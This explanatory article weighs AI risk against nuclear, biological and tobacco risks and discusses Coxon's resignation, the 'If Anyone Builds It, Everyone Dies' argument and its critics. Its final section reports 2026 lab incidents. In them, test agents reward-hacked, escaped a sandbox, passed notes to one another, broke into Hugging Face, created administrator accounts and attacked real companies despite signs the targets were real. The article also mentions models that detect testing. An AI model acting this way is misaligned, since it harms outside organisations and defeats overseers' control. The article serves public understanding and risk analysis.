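# Is AI research the most dangerous human activity? AI compared with nuclear, biological and other catastrophic risks

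## The claim and how it can be tested

Nuclear weapons, experiments on dangerous pathogens and increasingly capable artificial intelligence (AI) could each in principle kill a large part of humanity. Whether AI is the most dangerous of these became a public dispute on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted the passage the next day, and within ten days the post had more than 170 million views, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

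Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of making a model, at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that his argument was narrower than the headlines. Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the competitive pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers see the hazard and carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not make that choice alone. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares there would have vested, though he still held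 shares in OpenAI.

Coxon's post makes one claim about what AI developers believe and another about how AI compares with everything else people do. His colleagues' replies mostly concern the first. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), wrote that Coxon was right and estimated that AI has a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity in the coming ten years. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said that more senior employees were generally more worried. Marks was speaking for himself, not the company, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026).

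People at OpenAI said similar things. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research, had publicly asked whether things were moving too fast. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the day after the post, wrote that he expected humanity to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported. Together these statements are good evidence that many developers sincerely hold the fear, though how many is less clear. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, guesses that they are a substantial group, perhaps short of a majority, and thinks that life inside the companies distorts their judgement. But someone can sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone without having compared it with other risks.

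The best-known rejection came from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He described the reaction as a "doom loop" of fears about jobs, data centres and change, and said that markets, industry cooperation and work with government could reduce the harms. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) also describes his dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply-chain risk after talks over military use of its models failed. In the remarks reported there, Michael gave no estimate of his own and named no greater danger.

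Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has called an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Gizmodo's *The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All* offered two rival candidates for the most dangerous human activity: a current war in which one side has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, and the continuing emission of greenhouse gases.

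Another complaint was that Coxon had given no evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that he produced no emails, screenshots or cases in which managers had ignored a warning. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". This is a fair objection to the charge that the companies behave irresponsibly, and Coxon himself told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, though he feared that it would. The objection has less force against the claim that AI research is more dangerous than other activities, because that claim concerns systems nobody has built yet, and no leaked email could show whether people will be able to control them. Testing it means looking at the arguments, at what models have already done in laboratories, and at the record of the other activities.

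### From training to release

Judging whether the danger lies in AI research or in the use of its products requires knowing how companies make frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

The work starts with pretraining, in which developers feed a program vast amounts of text and other data, and the training process adjusts billions of internal numbers until the program predicts well what comes next. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is hard to direct. In later training, developers reward it for useful answers and completed tasks, and try to train it to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers then test what the model can do and how it behaves, often in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model away from the outside world. Coxon told Axios that models now detect when they are being tested and reason about it, which makes good behaviour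 in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

The company's own staff start using the model before its release, often well before. They now do much of this work through agents. The computer scientist Cal Newport describes an agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a model for the next step towards a goal and carries it out. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. This figure measures effort, not the speed of research.

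Companies can release a model in stages. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026) reported that in early September 2026 OpenAI was limiting access to GPT-6 Astra because of its skill at hacking, and that Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model from the general public for similar reasons. OpenAI had already begun training a significantly stronger model than Astra on 28 August, according to Nolan. The public may therefore be several months behind the most powerful system in existence.

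AI research means designing, training and testing new models before release, including the work that AI systems do inside the laboratory. Deployment means putting a trained model to use outside the research that produced it. Internal use, in which a developer uses its own models for its own work, often before release, lies between the two. The distinction is least clear when the internal work is building the next model. If AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same, the process is called recursive self-improvement, the prospect that most alarms Coxon and his colleagues.

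AI could cause harm in two main ways. The first is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon. Misuse usually requires access to a model, so most of it would result from deployment, except when a model is stolen from the laboratory. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. This could begin before a model is released, and in the summer of 2026 models being tested at both companies broke into outside computer systems.

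Hubinger called the risk from current models "low", according to an AFP report carried by CTV News. His 10% estimate therefore also concerns research, since it applies almost entirely to models that have yet to be developed. Someone could accept his estimate and still think today's chatbots are fairly safe.

Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, narrows the claim further. He argues that "AI" is the wrong name for what frightens people. The worrying systems, he says, are agents that have hacking tools, few limits on their actions and a model without its usual safeguards, and that run for days with nobody watching. Millions of programmers use tamer agents daily without alarm. Newport doubts that the worrying agents can become superintelligent on their own, and he believes the companies could drop them with almost no loss of revenue, though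 he gives no figures. If he is right, the dangerous activity is a small part of AI research. Coxon would presumably reply that the companies are racing to make agents more autonomous, so the field is heading toward that small part.

There is also a problem of bookkeeping. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard decomposition of risk:

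R = H × E × V

Here H is the probability of a hazard, E the value exposed to it, and V the vulnerability of what is exposed. If a terrorist uses a model to design a virus, Benthall says, the hazard is the virus; if a rogue system launches missiles, the hazard is the missiles. On this view, much of the alleged danger of AI is the danger of biological or nuclear weapons. A ranking could therefore count the same deaths twice, once under AI and once under the weapon. A reasonable rule is to attribute to AI only the increase in probability that it causes. That increase could be most of the total probability when the AI system is itself the adversary and the weapon is one of many it might choose.

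### What "most dangerous" can mean

"Most dangerous" could refer to any of these quantities:

- the number of people an activity kills now;
- its expected deaths, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the number it would kill;
- the chance that it causes a catastrophe, which forecasters often define as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years;
- the chance that it causes extinction, the death of all humans or, in some studies, of all but a few thousand;
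- the danger that one more year of the activity adds.

Tobacco's rank depends heavily on which measure of danger is used. The World Health Organization attributes more than 7 million deaths a year to it, which is far more than AI causes now. But no one expects smoking to cause human extinction, and it kills only about 0.4% of humanity over five years, too few to count as a catastrophe in the forecasters' sense.

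A sure loss and a small chance of a total one can go on the same scale. Suppose an activity certainly kills D people a year for T years. Its toll is D × T. Suppose another has a probability p of killing all N people alive during the same period. Its expected toll is p × N. The two are equal when

p = DT / N

Tobacco kills 7 million people a year, or 70 million in ten years. An activity would match that in expected deaths if its chance p of killing everyone within the decade were 70 million divided by the world population of 8.2 billion, or about 0.85%. With any higher chance, it would be worse than tobacco.

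The table sets tobacco beside two invented activities, both with round numbers and both over ten years.

| Activity | Deaths this year | Expected deaths in ten years | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco use | 7 million | 70 million | about 0 | about 0 |
| A 5% chance of killing 1 billion people at once | 0 | 50 million | 5% | 0 |
| A 0.5% chance of killing everyone | 0 | 41 million | 0.5% | 0.5% |

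Tobacco ranks first on present and expected deaths, the 5% risk ranks first on catastrophe, and the 0.5% risk ranks first on extinction. People who agree on every fact can therefore still disagree about which is most dangerous. Small changes in the inputs can also change the ranking. If the 0.5% risk were 1%, its expected toll would be 82 million deaths, more than tobacco's.

Hubinger's 10% would mean 820 million expected deaths, nearly twelve times tobacco's toll over the decade. Even if the true probability were a tenth of that, AI's expected toll would still be higher than tobacco's. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing, but he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological accidents seriously. The answer therefore depends largely on whether the true probability is above or below roughly 1%, and on whether anyone can know.

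The formula counts only people now alive, so the break-even point is much lower for anyone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent. It also gives a death at 75 the same weight as a death at 5. The result depends on the period chosen, and fifty years of tobacco deaths at the present rate would equal a 4.3% chance of extinction over those fifty years.

The danger added by one more year of research should be assessed separately, because that year's discoveries remain after it ends. Forking Paths' *We Don't Have to Destroy Ourselves* recounts how the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares technological progress to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible invention and none can be put back. People who keep drawing may eventually draw one that destroys them.

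Suppose a nuclear arsenal carries a 1% chance of catastrophe in each year that governments keep it, and dismantling it would remove most of the danger. Now suppose that past discoveries in some field have left a 2% chance of catastrophe that no halt can undo, and that another year of work would raise it to 3%. The extra year adds only one percentage point to the total, about the same as a year of keeping the arsenal. This added risk is a suitable measure for deciding whether to continue, and it is close to what Coxon has in mind. He later said that going slower could bring the risk down to zero, though only with "radical action", so he attributes the danger more to the speed of the work than to its subject.

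It also matters whether the extra year is one company's or every company's. If a competitor would build the same model three months later, a company that stops alone delays the danger by three months, while a halt by all of them could prevent it. Anthropic's reason for staying in the race depends on the small effect of stopping alone, and Coxon's case for coordination depends on the larger effect of stopping together.

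The discussion so far concerns total danger, without subtracting benefits. Interconnects is right that people should weigh the two together. A technology might have a 1% chance of killing everyone within ten years but also save 10 million lives a year. Over the decade, it would cause 82 million expected deaths and save 100 million lives, for a net gain of 18 million, but its chance of causing extinction would still be 1%. Coxon's sentence is about danger, so the benefits of AI do not make it false, though they do bear on whether anyone should stop. Coxon would keep some of those benefits, since he recommends putting uses such as medical discovery ahead of raw gains in intelligence.

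## The case for a unique danger: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In September 2025, a year before Coxon resigned, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the fullest argument that AI differs in kind from every other hazard. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Hiscott's *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains their view that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone on Earth to die as a result.

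Their claim is about what would happen if anyone built a superintelligence with methods like today's. It sets no date, so Coxon's "end of the decade" adds a forecast to the book's argument. MIRI's staff give their view on timing in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter statement of the case to which both authors contributed. They were unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away.

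### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the idea that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Bensinger and colleagues point out that once computers can do a task, they usually go on to do it far better and faster than people. Programs that play the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year.

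The next premise concerns how companies make these systems. Engineers write ordinary software line by line and can usually trace a fault to the line that causes it. Nobody writes a language model that way. Its behaviour comes from the billions of internal numbers, or parameters, that pretraining adjusts. The procedure, gradient descent, works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the model's latest error, and makes all those changes at once. In symbols, one step is

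θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of all parameters, L the measured error, ∇L the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η the size of the step. Training repeats this update a vast number of times. Developers choose the data and the measure of error, but not the mechanism that forms inside the model. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call AI "grown, not crafted". In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 2*, they add that many of the assumptions people usually make about their inventions don't hold for AI.

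From this they infer that training does not determine what a model will end up pursuing. Their main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which left humans with a liking for sweetness. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but has almost no calories, so the liking no longer reliably leads them to energy-rich food. Similarly, a model rewarded for helpful answers might acquire some other aim that produces helpful answers during training but different behaviour once the model has more options. Many different aims would earn the same reward in training, and nobody can yet tell from a model's parameters which one it has.

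The analogy shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how often. Natural selection also had no foresight, whereas AI developers can inspect a half-trained model, change the reward and start again. That makes them look more like dog breeders, who have been fairly successful at producing friendly dogs. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a badly bred dog is still weaker than its breeder, while a superintelligent AI would be more powerful than its developers.

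*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence with aims its makers did not intend would have reason to harm people even if it bore them no malice. Almost any large aim is easier to achieve with more energy, more computers and more time. People could interfere by switching the system off or building a second superintelligence with different aims, so removing their ability to interfere would help with nearly any aim. Many researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful. People might also die as a side effect, for instance if a system covered the Earth with factories and power plants until the planet was too hot to live on.

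Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that such a system would win. They compare humanity to an amateur facing a top chess program. Spectators can predict that the program will win but not which moves it will make, because predicting those would require playing as well as it does. The book includes a story in which a fictional model called Sable gets out of its developer's control, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually releases a pathogen. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as one possible path and do not expect the real one to resemble it.

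The last premise is that developers get no second attempt after the first failure. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but developers can only test methods of control on systems too weak to take over, and those methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this with three problems that have defeated competent engineers, and argues that a superintelligence would combine them all. Nobody can repair a space probe after launch, a nuclear reactor can run away faster than its operators react, and attackers search a computer's defences for the one flaw that the designer missed.

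If the argument is sound, most of the danger comes from research and internal use. Sable's escape begins while its developer is running it on hard mathematics problems, before any customer has used it. A rule that governed only the sale of AI would therefore apply too late.

### The properties said to make AI unique

This argument depends mainly on five properties. A superintelligence would pursue goals, apply its abilities to almost anything, and help to improve itself. Its makers could not understand its internal workings, and commercial competition would push them to work faster. Other technologies share several of these properties.

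Goal pursuit is the feature hardest to find in other dangers. A homing missile corrects its course towards a target, but it has only one target and cannot choose new means of reaching it. Pathogens evolve resistance to drugs without planning to, and a virus cannot notice that a laboratory is working on a vaccine. Until now, only people and their organisations have been able to foresee a countermeasure and prevent it. Governments with nuclear weapons do this all the time, but deterrence restrains them because each side could badly hurt the other. *AI Survival Stories*, an exchange between philosophers about how humanity might survive advanced AI, argues that deterrence requires the parties to be roughly comparable in power. People may have no way to threaten a far stronger AI.

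AI's generality is less distinctive. Nuclear weapons and pathogens are narrow by comparison, but electricity and ordinary computers are also used in nearly every industry, though people had to work out each use. An AI system that could switch from biology to finance to persuasion without a human expert at each stage would be new. It would also be harder to defend against, because nobody would know which kind of attack to prepare for.

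People have long used machine tools to make better machine tools, and for decades engineers have used computers to design faster chips. People still did most of the thinking, so progress went at their pace. If AI did the thinking too, progress might no longer be limited to that pace. Pathogens can also become more dangerous through mutation, but becoming more contagious doesn't make a virus better at designing new viruses. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a statement signed by the chief executive of Anthropic and by chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to the signatories, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it deliberately.

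People often work with things they do not fully understand. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, and biologists often cannot predict from a genetic sequence how a modified virus will behave. Physicists, by contrast, understand very well how nuclear weapons explode. Not knowing the mechanism matters less with an anaesthetic, because trials are a good guide to how later patients will react, and the drug does not behave differently when observed. With AI, tests may be becoming a less reliable guide. The newsletter issue *ai 185 preference cascade* summarises a warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that alignment is not keeping pace with capabilities and that people's ability to monitor the models is declining fast.

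Commercial rivalry is the least distinctive of the five. Oil companies and drug makers compete too, and the nuclear arms race was at least as intense, though governments ran it. Rivalry matters in AI because it makes developers hurry, and if the book is right, nobody will have a chance to correct the first serious mistake.

None of the properties on this list is unique to AI, except possibly planning. The case for a unique danger therefore depends on their combination, especially that of goal pursuit and opacity, which means a system can plan towards ends its makers cannot inspect. It also depends on the system being very capable. Today's models have all five properties to some degree, but Hubinger still calls the risk from them low.

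### Whether AI has wants

Critics disagree about which step of the argument is weak. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) expresses "no doubt" that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician and Fields medallist, also held this position in January 2025, when he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never published. He argued mainly that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and that it was far from clear that it would have any. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now calls this a "layer-1" argument, the kind that occurs to people when they first consider a subject and that has had a standard reply for years.

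Gowers had worried more about climate change than about AI, and he admits that he avoided the subject partly because he feared the moral duties it might bring. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, prompted him to read more by giving up mathematical research for AI safety and asking him to advise a new institute. The details that later emerged of the Hugging Face incident also prompted him. In that incident, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark in July 2026 attacked a company that hosts AI models. Gowers read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within a day and found it better than he had expected.

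By October he put the probability that AI has wants at "basically 100%", as Cheung notes in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*. Gowers does not mean feelings. He means "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims" that a system has because of its training. In this sense a chess program wants to protect its queen, and someone who plays against it does better by assuming so. Cheung writes Gowers's breakdown of the risk as a product:

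P(doom) = P(W) × P(K | W) × P(A | K, W)

Here W means that AI has wants, K that humanity's death is one of them, and A that the system is able to cause it. The vertical bar means "given that".

The definition is sensible, and it answers the objection that machines have no inner life, since behaviour alone can do damage. But P(W) is nearly 1 largely because the definition is so broad, so the dispute moves to P(K | W). The agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to succeed on a test. That aim led to a crime, but it was much narrower than the lasting aim for the whole world that the book's argument requires. Gowers himself is much less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares. He says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position, but thinks people should take the problem seriously because the stakes are so high that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more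 than eight million lives in expectation.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* disputes the same link on different grounds. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. The article objects that this definition already contains the conclusion, since it implies that any sufficiently intelligent system must be trying to shape the world. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it. Steering also needs feedback, memory, persistent goals and some means of acting.

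This is a good objection to the definition but a much weaker reason for reassurance, because developers add those missing parts when they turn a model into an agent. They do it because customers will pay for systems that finish long tasks without help. The book's premise could therefore be false of intelligence in general and still be true of the systems companies are building.

### From motive to annihilation

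Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, asks how machines would bring about "the complete annihilation of the human species" even if they had both the motive and the intelligence. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) writes that he has never seen anyone in the book's camp give a sophisticated answer. He calls the book the best attempt so far but finds its account of the extinction itself weak and unconvincing. He also says that people who imagine a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work and keep underestimating humanity.

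Marcus is not complacent about AI in general. When the book came out, he summed up his view in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He also thinks superintelligence will presumably arrive one day. Much of his 2026 essay is a separate complaint that a decade of talk about doom has attracted investors and made the leading companies richer and more powerful. That could be true regardless of whether the predictions of doom are correct.

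*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nobody should expect to foresee the moves of a much better chess player, which explains why the lack of a convincing story about how AI would kill everyone proves little. But a chess player can see the whole board, and each move does what the player expects. Someone planning to kill eight billion people would have to work through supply chains, laboratories and weather, with partial information and experiments that take weeks however fast the planner thinks. Killing the last million people, scattered over islands and mountains, might be harder than killing the first billion. In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether human extinction is feasible at all.

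Marcus's objection is strongest against the word "everyone" in the book's title, so how much it matters depends on whether one fears extinction or any AI takeover. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but they disagree more about whether everyone would die. A takeover that killed a tenth of humanity would be consistent with Marcus's objection and still be the worst event in history.

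### Whether anyone can build it

Cal Newport thinks the frightening part of AI is a small class of badly supervised agents. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he writes that nobody has any idea how to create a superintelligence and that it may not be possible. If it is, he argues, many key innovations are still missing, and making language models larger will not be nearly enough. The companies answer that their models will work out the rest, which he sees as a revival of the self-improvement story that futurists have told since the 1960s. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and he thinks even the mayhem is avoidable, because he blames the Hugging Face attacks on reckless experiments in pursuit of a test score.

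Newport published this on 10 September 2026. In November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, settled a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Generations of the best mathematicians had failed to settle it, so it is hard to maintain that AI research is stuck below the human level at hard thinking. The result does not refute Newport outright, because a proof can be checked step by step, which gives developers a clean training signal that doesn't exist for running a country or winning a war. Newport also insists that AI is much more than language models, so success in one field need not vindicate the companies' whole approach. But his confidence that superintelligence is far away looks less justified than it did in September. So does his dismissal of self-improvement, now that outside evaluators have measured faster progress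 at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI's help with the research.

A deeper problem with the objection that nobody knows how to build superintelligence is that developers may not need to know how. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody knows, and this is one of their reasons for alarm. Developers did not know how to write a program that could hold a conversation either, but they got one by training larger models on more data. If they can grow an ability without understanding it, their ignorance is poor evidence that superintelligence is far off.

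### Grave risk without certainty

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts most of the danger the book describes but rejects its certainty. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in January 2026 he thought it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. One of the abilities he lists is solving open mathematical problems, which AI had shown it could do by the end of the year.

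*On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, covers much of the dispute over Amodei's essay. Amodei compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He says a competent official might call that "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". He worries that the AI could go rogue, but also that terrorists could use it, that a dictator could control it, and that it could cause mass unemployment and upheavals nobody intends. He doesn't expect AI systems to keep one another in check, because companies train them in similar ways and they might all fail together.

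Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether catastrophe is inevitable. He says that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof, and that they assume an AI obsessed with a single narrow goal, whereas real models are psychologically more complicated. He makes the weaker claim that models behave in odd and unpredictable ways, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that in a very capable system it could threaten humanity's existence. He therefore favours limited rules now, and much stronger ones if concrete evidence of imminent danger appears.

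Yudkowsky replies, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that the number of goals is irrelevant. A superintelligence that wanted paperclips, staples and giant mechanical clocks would have as much use for the world's resources as one that wanted only paperclips, and he says writers use one goal because it is easier to explain. This is correct, but it answers only part of Amodei's point. A mind with many aims might include some that restrain the others, such as a reluctance to kill, and evidence about how training shapes real models is relevant to whether it would. Mowshowitz expects such restraints to fall away as a system becomes more capable, but nobody has yet had a system on which to test that forecast.

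In the same commentary, Harlan Stewart makes a complaint that is harder to answer. He says Amodei reverses the burden of proof by asking for proof that a project will destroy the world, when the developer should have to show that it will not. Stewart also doubts that a few years is enough time for the trial and error Amodei relies on. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic than Amodei but expects more time, giving powerful AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

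### Which premises carry the weight

The book's conclusion requires five steps: someone builds a superintelligence, it has aims its makers did not intend, those aims give it reason to remove people, nobody corrects it in time, and it succeeds in killing everyone. The fact that developers grow their models is evidence for the second step, not a separate step. For illustration, suppose someone gives each step the same probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

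| Probability of each step | Probability of all five |
|---|---|
| 99% | 95% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 40% | 1% |

Anyone who is nearly certain of the whole argument must therefore be nearly certain of every step. Yudkowsky and Soares can drop the first step, since they claim only what would happen if someone built superintelligence, but that leaves four. Yudkowsky has long objected to this kind of arithmetic, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people who split an event into stages tend to assign too low a probability to each stage and to overlook other routes to the same outcome. The warning is reasonable, because extinction could happen by a route that skips a step, for instance if a person ordered an obedient system to cause it.

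The bottom row matters most for Coxon's claim. Someone who thinks each step is more likely to fail than succeed still gets an overall probability of about 1%, which is roughly the level at which AI's expected deaths over a decade would overtake tobacco's. That comparison holds only if the steps happen within the decade, and the book gives no basis for judging whether they would. Still, AI could rank very high among human dangers even though the book's title is probably false.

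Lawfare's review rightly identifies three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. The book's claim that developers grow models they cannot read is close to a description of current practice, and it is hard to deny that power is useful for almost any large aim. The claim that training will almost certainly produce the wrong aims is much weaker, because it rests mainly on analogy. The claim that everyone would die is also much weaker, though a reader can fear takeover or mass death without accepting it.

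I would put the sharp line between safe practice and the single fatal attempt among the weak premises too.

The argument assumes that capability jumps from harmless to overwhelming with little in between. If progress is gradual, or if AI spreads slowly through society, developers will see lesser failures first and have some chance to learn from them. Such failures have already happened inside laboratories, so people can now observe how well developers learn from them.

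## Harm before release: the AI laboratory incidents of 2026

Between January and July 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the computers of organisations unconnected to the tests. No customers were involved, and nobody had told the models to attack those organisations. AI research can therefore harm outsiders before a model is deployed. People disagree about how severe that harm can be and whether it will stay as small as it has been.

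### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark OpenAI uses to measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it puts on its products and relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet.

In its technical report, OpenAI traced the incident to May, when some training tasks were accidentally impossible because they needed files that the agents had no approved way to fetch. The agents kept trying and began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call linked it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the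 agents' activity knocked out the package store, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline and made repairs, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

A day later, agents were on the internet again. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut the intruders out on 13 July. It announced the intrusion three days later without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

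OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. It learned only on 20 July that its agents might be responsible for the breach, after an alert the day before about activity inside its own systems. By then, agents had gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a separate run on the same day, another internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

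The company told Hugging Face at once, stopped the tests and disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack.

The victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI took twelve days after the agents returned to the internet to connect them to the attack. Its staff had seen signs of trouble in May, June and early July. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response, and admits that the leaders in charge of incidents had not understood what the messages between agents meant. Accidents in older industries often develop the same way, with several people each seeing part of the problem.

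OpenAI classes the agents' behaviour as reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task in the intended way. It attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that led them away from the task. None of these factors is rare individually, though the combination may have been. OpenAI finds reward hacking in every current frontier model, and developers are deliberately training models to persist.

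After the incident, OpenAI also built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that surround it in ChatGPT. In this respect, the same model can be far more dangerous in the laboratory than in deployment, because researchers remove the restraints to measure how it behaves without them.

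### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests that day, had found three incidents by the next day, and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, which had gone undetected since January.

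In tests built by the company Irregular, each of Anthropic's models had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The models therefore did not have to break out of anything to get online, and each ended up attacking a real target.

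| Model under test | Damage outside the test | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data from a real company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran; entered a security company's database | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
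| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Carried on for a while, then stopped |

In July Anthropic blamed these incidents mainly on the faulty set-up. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and the company thought this was arguably a reasonable mistake. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Anthropic largely withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and rerun it from various points in the incident. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model wrote more often that it might do harm, but it behaved much the same and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model one piece of evidence at a time, without the preceding events, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the system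 was real.

Anthropic now attributes the attacks to two faults in the models themselves, recklessness and biased reasoning. Biased reasoning here means interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. In most reruns, the newest of the three models continued the attack. The most encouraging detail of the July account had been that this model stopped by itself.

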